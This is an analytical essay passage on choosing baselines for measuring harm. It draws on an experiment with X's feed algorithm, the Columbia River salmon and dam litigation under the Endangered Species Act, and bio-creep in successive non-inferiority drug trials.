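Researchers have to switch ranking on to see what it does to people who aren't already using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this on X. (Germain Gauthier is a social scientist at Bocconi University, not the philosopher who wrote *Morals by Agreement*.) In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so some people were already on the chronological feed and the researchers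 could move them without X's cooperation.

The researchers recruited US users who were on X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. About 85% said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

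Because the assignment was random, some people in each starting group had to switch and the others stayed where they were. The effect of switching on is the difference between chronological users who moved to the algorithm and chronological users who didn't. The effect of switching off is the same comparison among people who started on the algorithm. The table gives both effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. (The intervals for switching off are approximate and come from the published estimates and sample sizes.)

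| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (−1 to 3) |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (−4 to 2) |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (−4 to 2) |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−4 to 1) |
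| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (−3 to 3) |

The first column is based on 1,206 people and the second on 3,759, though fewer answered the question about Zelensky, and the data on followed accounts cover only 2,387 people in total. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right on all three political questions, while switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. Switching it on also raised Gauthier and colleagues' combined index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of this increase, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

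Switching the feed algorithm on or off didn't change partisanship or affective polarisation. On a combined measure of the two, the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off.

The X experiment can explain only some of Meta's results. It shows that switching on an algorithmic feed can change opinions on current events even though switching it off changes nothing, so Meta's feeds could have influenced political attitudes before its experiments found no effect on them. But the X experiment doesn't support the same explanation for polarisation, because seven weeks of the algorithm didn't increase it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about the parties may be too rigid to change so quickly. However, another independent study on X did affect polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down within the algorithmic feed,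 so these feelings are not completely rigid.

### Whether the asymmetry is real

Finding an effect in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the effects differ, because researchers can miss a real effect when a group is too small. But the group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, so a lack of data is not a good explanation for the missing effect.

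Gauthier and colleagues tested whether the two effects were equal and opposite, and put the results in their supplementary information rather than the main article. The published figures are enough for a rough version of the test. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. On the combined index they add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.049, so the sum is nearly three standard errors from zero and very unlikely to have arisen by chance. For the question about the Trump investigations, the sum is 4.5 points with a standard error of about 2.8, which could easily be chance. The evidence of asymmetry is therefore fairly strong for political opinions taken together, but not for every question.

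It is harder to rule out that different kinds of people react differently. The researchers randomised who switched, but users had chosen their starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%), and they more often used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

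Such a trait could produce the result without the algorithm having any lasting influence. Suppose some people react strongly to ranked feeds, notice this, and choose the chronological feed to avoid it. Switching the algorithm on would then change their opinions. The people who stayed on the default ranked feed would be those it barely affects, so switching it off would hardly change their opinions.

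The levels of opinion are consistent with two explanations. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had no positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithm, 41% of those who stayed on it, and 40% of those who switched away from it. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm shifts opinions within seven weeks and they never shift back. But the similarity of the last three figures could also be a coincidence, if people who began on the algorithm were already less favourable to Zelensky.

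The users' history makes a fully permanent effect less plausible. Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, and by 2023 people had to opt out of it to get a chronological feed, so many of the chronological users had presumably spent some time on the ranked feed. If the algorithm's effects were permanent and always the same, they would already have been at 41%, and switching it back on would have changed little. Perhaps they left the ranked feed early, or its effect wore off. The algorithm may also have promoted different content before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

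No group in the experiment went on to the algorithm and then off again, so the researchers infer persistence by combining results from two different sets of people. A press release on the study, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), goes further, stating that the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed". An article from the Australian university QUT likewise describes users' new following patterns as having endured after they switched back. Both accounts may be right, but the experiment didn't observe this directly.

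Outside experts were mostly impressed by the study but cautious about how long its effects last. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría called the research rigorous, but noted that a seven-week study couldn't show the effects of years of exposure. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades. The philosopher Belén Laspra thought the persistence of the effect was probably the study's most significant contribution, but that personality or stronger political leanings might explain both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

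### The accounts that users keep following

The list of accounts people follow is the best evidence of lasting influence. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see on each feed, algorithmic and chronological. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations.

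People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow different accounts, especially those of conservative activists. The share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed rose by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32) relative to people who stayed on the chronological feed. This change has a lasting effect, because a followed account's posts also appear in the chronological feed until the user unfollows it. The mix of followed accounts didn't change detectably among people who switched the algorithm off.

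Gauthier and colleagues then compared what the two groups of users who had started on the chronological feed would see if both used that feed. For those who had spent the experiment on the algorithmic feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5), a 60% increase. There had been no such difference before the experiment. I find this more convincing than the comparison of opinions, because it doesn't require people who started on different feeds to be alike. It shows that a few weeks of algorithmic ranking changed what people would see with the ranking turned off, at least when the experiment ended.

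A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a feed that never had an algorithm. For someone who has spent years on X, the chronological feed shows posts from accounts that the algorithm helped them find. Switching the algorithm off stops it from ordering posts and adding posts from strangers, but doesn't undo its effect on who the user follows. A company could also remove from the feed every account that a user found through a recommendation, but the user would have found some of those accounts anyway and may now be glad to follow them.

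Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why leaving a platform has had political effects when switching off its ranking has not. People who deactivate Facebook lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. In the 2018 experiment, they became less polarised. In another experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. A company's measured influence against a stop-now baseline can therefore depend on whether the baseline stops the ranking or the person's use of the whole platform.

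The lean in the accounts people follow could have arisen without anyone at X favouring conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, argues that the algorithm promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. Among the posts that the extension recorded, those in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. In a different country or year, the same rule might have pushed people to the left.

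### Comparing people after both return to the same feed

Researchers could fairly easily add the missing step to the X experiment. They could take people who have always used the chronological feed, move a random half to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, and then move them back. A survey some months later would compare the two groups while both were using the chronological feed. Any difference between them would be the lasting effect of the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed.

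Hohnhold and colleagues used this design to study Google's search ads, and they call the final stage a post-period. They needed it because the lasting effects were much smaller than the immediate ones. While two groups are seeing different ads, a seasonal change or a software update can affect their responses more than months of learning do. The researchers tried to correct for this with statistical models but found it basically impossible, so they relied on the post-period. They also compared the groups before the treatment began to check that they started out alike.

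A drawback is that researchers can learn nothing until the treatment ends, which may take months. Hohnhold and colleagues avoided this by adding another group. Each day they drew a new sample of people who normally saw the old ads and showed them the new ads for that day only. They then compared this group with people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads, so a difference in how often they clicked had to come from the longer exposure. Researchers could do the same with a feed by switching a new sample of chronological users to the algorithm each day. This would work well for clicks but less well for political opinions, which researchers have to measure with surveys.

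Post-periods measure only the effect of exposure that differs between the groups. Suppose everyone has used a ranked feed for ten years, and researchers switch it off for half of them for three months and then back on. One group has then had ten years and three months of exposure, and the other has had ten years. If the first ten years had already changed users' opinions as much as the feed ever would, both groups will give the same answers, and the comparison won't show the effect of those ten years. Hohnhold and colleagues could find the effect they were looking for because they introduced the difference in exposure themselves.

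### Starting with new users

A company could instead randomly assign people a ranked or chronological feed when they open an account. They would not yet follow any accounts suggested by the platform's own algorithm. Díaz Catalán notes that the X experiment recruited only frequent users, so it can't show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer.

With enough new users and a long enough follow-up, this design could show how ranking influences people over several years, including any effect that never reverses. It would also avoid the problem of people choosing their own starting feed. If the company later moved half of the ranked users to the chronological feed, it could measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off in people who were alike at the start.

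But a new user who joins X after five years on TikTok or Facebook brings opinions that other ranked feeds may have shaped, just as Bob might arrive at a new recommender already believing conspiracy theories. New users also join a platform where the most popular accounts gained some of their followers through the algorithm. Both groups will see those accounts, so the experiment can't measure that part of the algorithm's influence. And people who join today may differ from those who joined ten years ago, so we couldn't infer from the results how much those earlier users have changed.

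### Holding users back from the beginning

The most useful comparison for influence that has already happened is with people who never got the algorithm. Twitter had a group close to this. In a long-running experiment, it kept a random set of nearly two million daily active accounts on a reverse chronological feed without personalisation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) compared this group with users on the ranked timeline and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

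A holdout like this is random, so it avoids the main weakness of the X experiment, where people had chosen the chronological feed. If it begins when the ranking does, it also includes effects that a later switch-off would miss. It comes closest to a never-deployed baseline, at least for the users in it.

A group given the chronological feed becomes a worse approximation of users without the ranking as the years pass. People who dislike the chronological feed may use the platform less or leave, and those who remain are then no longer comparable with other users. As with any held-back group, the ranking also still affects them through their friends, and through journalists who use the platform. Selecting different users for the comparison can't fix this once the ranking has influenced the society they all live in.

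A company also can't create such a group afterwards. If it takes a random million people off the ranked feed today, they keep their followed accounts and their opinions, so the experiment is another test of switching the ranked feed off. Outside researchers can do little about this on their own because they depend on platforms for access and data. Bagchi and colleagues report that Facebook had not updated the dataset they used since 2022, and that X and Reddit had also become less transparent.

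Even a good holdout shows an algorithm's effects only on the outcomes researchers measure. Huszár and colleagues used Twitter's holdout to measure which politicians' posts the algorithm amplified. To learn whether the ranking had changed users' own politics, researchers would also have had to survey users in both groups about their opinions.

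## Existing dams in the environmental baseline of the Columbia River

Nobody can compare the Columbia River with an undammed copy, the way Twitter could compare users with and without its ranked timeline. The US government began damming the river in the 1930s, and many salmon now must pass several dams on their way to the sea and again when they return to spawn. According to AP's *Judge orders changes to Columbia and Snake river dam operations* (2026), the basin once had at least 16 stocks of salmon and steelhead (a sea-going trout), of which four are extinct and seven are endangered or threatened. For about thirty years, federal agencies and their critics have argued in court over how much of the continuing harm to count as an effect of running the dams today.

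### Adding to a baseline or subtracting it

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to ensure that its actions are not likely to jeopardise the continued existence of a listed species. On the Columbia, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation manage the dams. The National Marine Fisheries Service reviews their plans and gives its conclusion in a document called a biological opinion. If the service finds jeopardy, the agencies have to change the plan.

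The service judges a plan's effects against an "environmental baseline". Under the regulation that applied in the Ninth Circuit's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008), this baseline includes the past and present effects of all human activity in the area and the expected effects of federal projects that have already been through consultation. It is a status-quo baseline that the law updates, because once a project has passed review, the next reviewer takes its effects as given.

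A reviewer can add the plan's effects to such a baseline and ask whether the species can survive the total. A river in bad condition then counts against a new plan, because the fish can withstand less further harm. Alternatively, the reviewer can subtract the baseline and consider only the difference the plan makes, which leaves out the river's bad condition.

### The 2004 opinion step by step

In 2000, the fisheries service added the effects of the planned dam operations to the environmental baseline and found that running the dams as planned would jeopardise eight listed species. It accepted the plan only in combination with hatchery and habitat projects elsewhere. A district court rejected the service's opinion in 2003 because it relied on federal projects that had not gone through consultation and on other projects that were not reasonably certain to happen.

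The service's next opinion, in November 2004, covered dam operations up to 2014 and found no jeopardy to any of thirteen listed species. The service reached this finding after changing its method, and cited no improvement in the condition of the fish.

The service put the dams into the baseline, along with all the past and present effects of running them. It then decided that the agencies had no choice about some of what they did for flood control, irrigation and power generation, and removed those parts of the proposed operation from the action under review. It devised a "reference operation" to represent everything the agencies supposedly couldn't change. This was a hypothetical way of running the existing dams that the service considered the best possible for the fish. The service compared the proposed operation with the reference operation, and would consider the wider condition of the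 species only if the difference was appreciable.

Some made-up numbers show what this comparison leaves out. Suppose that 100 young salmon set off for the sea:

| Conditions on the river | Fish that reach the sea |
|---|---|
| No dams | 85 |
| Dams run entirely for the benefit of the fish | 65 |
| Reference operation: dams run for the fish, after flood control, irrigation and power | 50 |
| Proposed operation | 47 |

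Of every 100 fish, the dams and their operation kill 38. Of these, 20 die because the dams exist and 15 because of duties that the service treats as fixed, so the service attributes only 3 to the proposed operation. If it considers 3 in 100 too few to be appreciable, it ends its analysis at that point.

Suppose the species needs 55 of every 100 fish to reach the sea to maintain its numbers. It will die out under both the proposed and the reference operation, but the service will have found no jeopardy. If the agencies do have a choice about flood control, irrigation and power, they could save the species by running the dams differently.

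The reference operation was stricter than a prior-policy baseline, under which an unchanged plan would have scored zero instead of 3. But the service treated the harm from an existing practice as unavoidable wherever it believed the law required that practice.

### A "slow slide into oblivion"

The district court rejected the 2004 opinion in 2005. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision in April 2007 and amended its opinion a year later. The appeals court called the service's method a sleight of hand under which "the dead fish were really alive".

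The court's main argument was that if the service need only ask whether a plan is appreciably worse than the baseline, a species "could be gradually destroyed" provided that "each step on the path to destruction is sufficiently modest". It called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and one of the ills the Act is meant to prevent. The word "appreciably" allows small harms and the regulation moves the baseline, so if successive steps keep harming the fish, the result is the ratchet from the worked example.

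Reviewers can also make each step smaller by assessing a shorter period. *Wild Fish Conservancy v. Salazar* concerned a federal hatchery in the Columbia basin that limited the movement of another native fish. The Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles freshwater species, reasoned that the population had persisted for over 70 years without access to migratory spawners, so five more years of limited access would not jeopardise it. If the population survived those five years, the Service could make the same argument for the next five.

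The Ninth Circuit required the fisheries service to add the plan's effects to the existing condition of the fish and judge the result. It did not require the service to use the undammed river as the baseline or to keep a running total. In the made-up example, the species needs 55 of every 100 fish to reach the sea. A plan that kills 3 more fish is tolerable if 80 would otherwise reach the sea, but not if 57 would, because that leaves 54. To apply this check, the service has to know what the species needs, but not what the river was like a century ago.

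A floor of this kind still allows a lot of harm. Ten plans that each kill 3 more fish could reduce the number from 85 to 55, and every one would pass. The court held that the service must consider a species' chances of recovery as well as survival. This raised the floor somewhat, because a species can survive for a long time with no prospect of recovering.

The service objected that if reviewers had to count the condition of the river, agencies could do nothing once a species was in danger. The court answered that an agency jeopardises a species only if it causes "some deterioration in the species' pre-action condition". An agency may therefore still act when a species is in danger, as long as it does not make the species' condition worse.

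This answer brings back part of the status-quo baseline. This caused no difficulty for salmon in decline, since an operation that goes on killing them makes their condition worse. But if a species had levelled off at a low number after decades of the same operation, as the anger of the feed's users did, an agency that carried on could say that nothing was deteriorating. The best reply is that the operation still prevents recovery, but the court expected that harm to recovery alone would not often lead to a finding of jeopardy.

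### What an agency has no power to change

The government's position rests on the principle that nobody should have to answer for what they can't avoid. In *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that limits section 7 to discretionary agency actions. It reasoned that if a statute requires an agency to do something, the agency "simply lacks the power" to ensure that doing it won't jeopardise a species.

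This is a good argument for the dams' existence. The engineers who planned the operation in 2004 had not decided to build the dams. If a reviewer blamed them for every fish the dams kill, perhaps no way of running the dams would pass, and the review couldn't help them choose between a better way and a worse one. Nossaman's *ESA Regulations* (2025) likewise argues that reviewers must separate an action's effects from the baseline to determine whether the action itself, rather than the many other things that affect a species, endangers it.

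The Ninth Circuit accepted that the existence of the dams belongs in the baseline, but not that their operation does. In *Home Builders*, a statute required an agency to take a specific step once certain conditions were met, so the agency couldn't obey both that statute and section 7. For the Columbia, Congress had only set broad goals. It required the agencies to control floods and sell some power, but didn't specify how to control the floods or how much power to sell. The agencies could choose how to pursue these goals, and section 7 covers that choice.

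The fisheries service also admitted that it had adopted the reference operation to avoid working out exactly how much discretion the agencies had. That badly weakens its case, because an agency can't excuse a harm by saying it had no choice unless someone has established that this is true.

### The definition since 2019

The baseline's definition now refers to agency discretion. *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Interagency Cooperation Regulations* (2025), a proposal by the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, describes how the definition has changed. In 2019, the services defined the baseline separately and added a sentence that includes in it the consequences of ongoing activities and existing facilities that are "not within the agency's discretion to modify". In 2024, they deleted "ongoing", which they thought distracted from the question of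 discretion, and specified that the activities and facilities must be federal. In November 2025, they proposed restoring the 2019 sentence.

The services say that none of these edits changes the sentence's meaning. That seems right, since the test is the same in every version. The sentence excludes from the baseline any activity that the agency can change, however long it has been going on.

Other parts of the 2025 proposal could matter more. Reviewers would evaluate the baseline "at the time of the proposed action" and use the species' "current condition." The services describe this as their existing practice, but the proposal would make explicit that the baseline resets at each review to however many fish are left.

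Under the proposal, reviewers would also consider whether a consequence "would occur regardless of whether the proposed action goes forward", and if so, treat it as not caused by the action. This test is sensible for a new bridge, but for an existing dam the result depends on what would happen without the new operating plan. If the agency would keep running the dam under the old plan, any harm common to both plans would occur regardless, so the test uses a prior-policy baseline. If the agency may not run the dam without an approved plan, that harm counts as caused by the action. The proposed wording doesn't settle which comparison to use.

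In *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026), the federal court for the Northern District of California found four of six challenged provisions of the 2019 and 2024 rules unlawful. The ruling restored an older definition of an action's effects, under which reviewers add those effects to the baseline, but left the separate definition of the baseline in force, according to National Law Review's *Court Resets Key ESA Section 7 Consultation Standards* (2026).

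Under one of the four provisions, damage to a species' critical habitat had counted since 2019 only if it appreciably reduced the value of the habitat "as a whole". The larger the habitat, the more of it an agency could damage without reaching that threshold, and several agencies could each damage a different part. The court held that the words "as a whole" contradicted the Act.

The government has appealed. The services told the court they expected to submit final versions of their 2025 proposals by 31 October 2026, but they do not appear to have published a final consultation rule by early December.

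### Whether the agency could now do otherwise

The dispute depends on whether the agency could now act differently. If it could, its conduct stays out of the baseline, and a reviewer can count the resulting harm against the agency. This test separates a dam built in the 1930s from the decision about how much water to send through its turbines next summer. Age doesn't matter under this test, so a ten-year-old ranking rule that a company could change tomorrow would also stay out of the baseline.

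The test handles the lasting effects of past conduct less well. The 2004 baseline included the effects of everything the agencies had done to the fish in earlier years, even where they had been free to act differently. For the feed, the baseline would include the anger that ten years of ranking have produced. In this respect the test works like a stop-now baseline. It also shares that baseline's difficulty with inaction, since the water has to go somewhere and so there is no neutral way to stop operating a dam. The reference operation was an attempt to solve this real problem.

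The answer also depends on who counts as the agent. Under the services' 2025 proposal, only the discretion of the agency that proposed the action counts. The Corps of Engineers may have no authority to remove a dam, but the government as a whole has more options. In 2023, the Biden administration agreed to spend $1 billion over a decade on restoring salmon. The Trump administration cancelled the agreement in 2025, objecting that it could have led to breaching four dams on the Snake River, the Columbia's largest tributary. If the agent is the United States, keeping those dams is continuing conduct.

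An agent can also give up its discretion. Suppose an agency signs a forty-year contract to deliver irrigation water. A year later, it could argue that it can no longer change the deliveries, so their effects belong in the baseline. A company could make the same argument about a ranking rule it had promised its advertisers. To prevent this, a reviewer would have to ask whether the agent had a choice when it made the commitment, as well as whether it has one now.

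An agent that could act differently may still be exempt from the test, depending on how a court defines the action. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept its air-quality standards for nitrogen oxides and particulate matter and tightened the one for sulfur oxides. The challengers wanted the EPA to consider the continuing harm that such pollution does to listed species. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Affirms EPA’s “No Effects” ESA Determination*, the court held that this harm was not an effect of the rule because it would occur "even if EPA had promulgated no rule at all".

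On that reasoning, a decision to leave a standard alone has no effects, although the EPA could have chosen a stricter one. Federal agencies run the Columbia dams themselves, while the EPA only limits pollution that others emit, and this difference may justify the different results. Leaving a standard alone looks more like failing to help than like doing harm. But a dam operator would benefit from the same reasoning if it could describe its own conduct as declining to change an old plan.

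The Columbia litigation has continued over a 2020 biological opinion that also found no jeopardy. In February 2026, Judge Michael Simon found that the challengers were likely to succeed. *States, tribes get partial victory in Columbia basin salmon battle*, in Missoula Current, reports that he called the opinion's analysis "novel", the Ninth Circuit's word for the 2004 opinion's analysis. He also noted that the proposed operation largely continued earlier operations that courts had found unlawful, and he did not excuse the agencies for having long run the dams that way.

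Simon nevertheless relied on past practice in his order. The challengers wanted lower reservoirs, which they argued would help fish travel faster, and the government wanted higher ones. Simon kept the reservoirs at their 2025 levels and required nearly the same flow of water past the turbines as in earlier years, reasoning that the agencies had long run a safe and reliable power system this way. That record is good evidence about the power supply but gives much less reassurance about the salmon, whose prospects Simon considered as bad as they had ever been, or worse. The order protects the fish from the government's plan but changes very little from the year before.

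## Successive drug trials that each allow a slightly worse treatment

The Ninth Circuit worried that a series of modest steps could destroy a species. Drug regulators, who have better numbers, have a similar worry about successive trials that each allow a slightly worse treatment.

When an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, doctors usually can't ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug doesn't have to be better. It may be easier to take or have fewer side effects, and patients may accept a slightly lower chance of a cure in return. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug passes if it isn't worse than the existing one by more than a margin that the researchers set in advance. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration,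 writes the condition as

C − T < M

where C is the effect of the existing drug (the comparator), T is the effect of the new drug, and M is the margin. Since a trial can only estimate C − T, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for it, and the new drug passes if the upper end of the interval is below M.

The comparator is a prior-policy baseline because doctors already prescribe it, and the margin M is the tolerance. A drug can pass even when the trial shows it is worse than the comparator. In one of FDA's illustrations, the whole confidence interval favours the comparator, but its upper end is still below the margin. FDA stresses that passing shows a drug works, not that it works as well as the comparator.

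If the new drug becomes the comparator in the next trial, the margin applies again from a lower starting point. Researchers call the resulting loss of effectiveness "bio-creep".

### From 70% to 46% in six steps

Suppose that placebo cures 40% of patients and the first drug cures 70%. Each later drug cures 4 percentage points fewer than the one before it, which is within the 5-point margin that regulators allow. Suppose also, for now, that trials measure these differences exactly.

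| Drug | Patients cured | Advantage over placebo | Share of first drug's advantage kept | Share of comparator's advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | 70% | 30 points | | |
| Successor 1 | 66% | 26 | 87% | 87% |
| Successor 2 | 62% | 22 | 73% | 85% |
| Successor 3 | 58% | 18 | 60% | 82% |
| Successor 4 | 54% | 14 | 47% | 78% |
| Successor 5 | 50% | 10 | 33% | 71% |
| Successor 6 | 46% | 6 | 20% | 60% |
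| Successor 7 | 42% | 2 | 7% | 33% |

Every drug in the table passes its trial, but by the sixth successor, patients have lost four fifths of the first drug's benefit over placebo. An eighth successor would cure 38% of patients, fewer than placebo does.

Regulators can stop this by holding every new drug to a fixed standard, such as keeping at least half of the first drug's advantage over placebo. That advantage is 30 points, so a new drug must beat placebo by at least 15, which sets the floor at 55%. The floor is the same for every successor, so the third passes with 58% and the fourth fails with 54%.

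The rule's effect depends on whose advantage it refers to. If each drug has to keep half of its own comparator's advantage, the sixth successor still passes, because it keeps 6 points out of 10, and only the seventh fails. At worst, each drug keeps exactly half of what the last one had, and the advantage falls from 30 points to 15, 7.5 and 3.75. FDA's margins are also based on the comparator's advantage. The largest margin it allows, M1, is the comparator's whole advantage over placebo, and the usual one, M2, is the part of that advantage that doctors can accept losing.

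### Why drugs close to the margin usually fail

Real trials have sampling error, which makes it harder for the new drug to pass. Suppose the first successor's true cure rate is 66%, and researchers give each drug to 1,000 patients. The confidence interval extends about 4 points either side of the observed difference, so the new drug passes only if its observed cure rate is less than 1 point worse, which happens about 7% of the time. The chance that six such drugs pass in a row is below one in a million. A drug that is only 1 point worse has an almost even chance of passing, so the losses a trial allows tend to be small.

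A small sample makes even a good drug likely to fail a non-inferiority trial, whereas short tests made it easier for a bad feed release to pass. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) gives an example from lung cancer. An earlier trial had estimated the drug docetaxel's effect very imprecisely, so to show that it kept half of that effect, a new drug, pemetrexed, would have had to look about 1% better than docetaxel in a trial with 400 events (such as deaths).

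When patients in a trial skip their assigned drug or switch to the other one, the two groups become more alike, which favours the new drug. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020), if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

### Simulated chains of trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of eleven trials to see how often bio-creep would happen. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug. Patients on placebo had events at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, in which each new drug had to keep half of its comparator's effect. In most settings, a drug that passed became the next comparator only if it also looked better than the current one, so effectiveness could fall only when a worse drug looked better in its trial.

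They ran each setting 1,000 times and counted the runs in which at least one ineffective drug was approved. They called a drug ineffective if the placebo rate was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug. The table shows the results for a setting in which new drugs were on average much weaker than the first.

| Patients who can benefit from this type of drug | Runs with an ineffective drug, 100 events per trial | 500 events per trial |
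|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| A share that varies at random | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| A share that falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 10.2% |

The falling share represents patients who have found a drug that works for them and no longer join trials. Larger trials help much less in that case, because they compare the new treatment with the comparator more precisely but don't correct an outdated estimate of how well the comparator works.

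Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated a setting closer to the six successors. They drew each new drug from a narrow range centred slightly below the current standard, while the share of patients who could benefit kept falling. An ineffective drug won approval in 23% of runs, and one worse than placebo in 13%. Neither happened when the centre of the range stayed fixed instead of following the standard down. Creep was therefore most common when new drugs tended to be slightly worse than the standard at the time.

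The results also depend on whether analysts properly account for error. Only the first drug in a chain has been tested against a placebo, so researchers have to estimate each later drug's advantage over placebo by adding up the differences found in successive trials, and the errors accumulate. If the standard error is 1.5 points in the placebo trial and 3 points in each of the next two trials, the standard error of the third drug's advantage over placebo is √(1.5² + 3² + 3²) = 4.5 points. A careful analyst will therefore demand stronger results as the chain gets longer. When the simulated analysts ignored the uncertainty about the comparator, ineffective drugs were approved in up to 48% of runs.

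A first trial that overestimates its drug by chance can also weaken the anchor. In one setting, the first trial overestimated the first drug by more in the runs that later produced an ineffective drug, with an average estimated ratio of about 1.93, compared with 1.74 in the other runs. If regulators overestimate the first drug's effect, half of the estimated effect can be most of the real effect.

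These simulations count only drugs that are nearly useless or worse. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, count a drug as a failure if it loses too much of the standard drug's effect. This is the right test for an illness like bacterial pneumonia, where patients would suffer from getting an antibiotic meaningfully less effective than the best one available. They found that the risk of such failure can be great even when the standard drug's effect never changes. The two studies are compatible, since a drug can lose much of the original benefit long before it becomes as bad as placebo.

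### Whether new treatments are worse on average

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 real trials. For outcomes such as cured or not cured, the median margin was 10 percentage points, twice the one in the example. They then simulated each trial many times to find the probability that a treatment that passed was worse than its comparator, and the median across trials was 56%.

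Gladstone and Vach assumed that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse than the comparator, and calculated how many of them the margins would screen out. On average, 52% of the treatments that passed were still worse, which is a separate figure from the 56% above. If half of the treatments were worse to begin with, the share would fall to 36%.

Gladstone and Vach cite two studies of how actual treatments performed in trials. One covered 170 published trials, and the other was their own study using trial registers. In both, new treatments were on average about as good as their comparators. Gladstone and Vach therefore accept that their more optimistic assumption may be the more realistic one.

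This is fairly good evidence against a general decline in medicine, because such a decline would require new treatments to tend to be worse than the ones they are tested against. But an average over all fields could hide a decline in one of them, and it doesn't track any single series of drugs in which each was tested against the one before.

Successive trials are most likely to drift toward worse treatments when researchers are deliberately cutting treatment back. They might test a seven-day course of antibiotics against a ten-day course, then a five-day course against the seven-day one. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this drift by testing all the durations in one trial, so that no shortened course becomes the standard for a still shorter one.

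### Choosing the comparator

Regulators could also stop the decline by always using the best available treatment as the comparator, as Odem-Davis and Fleming recommend. In the example, the first drug would remain the comparator, and the second successor would fail because it is 8 points worse. The baseline would then change only when a better drug became available.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes this approach for some purposes. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) distinguishes two aims. A company may want to show absolute efficacy, meaning that its drug is better than placebo, or relative efficacy, meaning that the drug isn't worse than the comparator by more than patients can accept. For relative efficacy, the comparator should usually be the best available treatment. EMA commonly expects evidence of relative efficacy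 where losing some of the existing drug's effect could do serious or irreversible harm. Otherwise absolute efficacy is the typical aim, and the sixth successor meets that standard because its 46% is higher than placebo's 40%.

To show absolute efficacy, a trial needs a comparator whose advantage over placebo is well measured. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result against an earlier drug. If there is no well-established standard treatment, *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) advises researchers to test whether the new treatment is better.

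A strict anchor can exclude useful treatments. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) points out that when the comparator is highly effective, a new treatment can fail the usual rules and still benefit public health. For instance, if an existing treatment prevents 95% of infections, one that prevents 45% keeps less than half of that effect, but it could still help people who can't get or won't take the better one.

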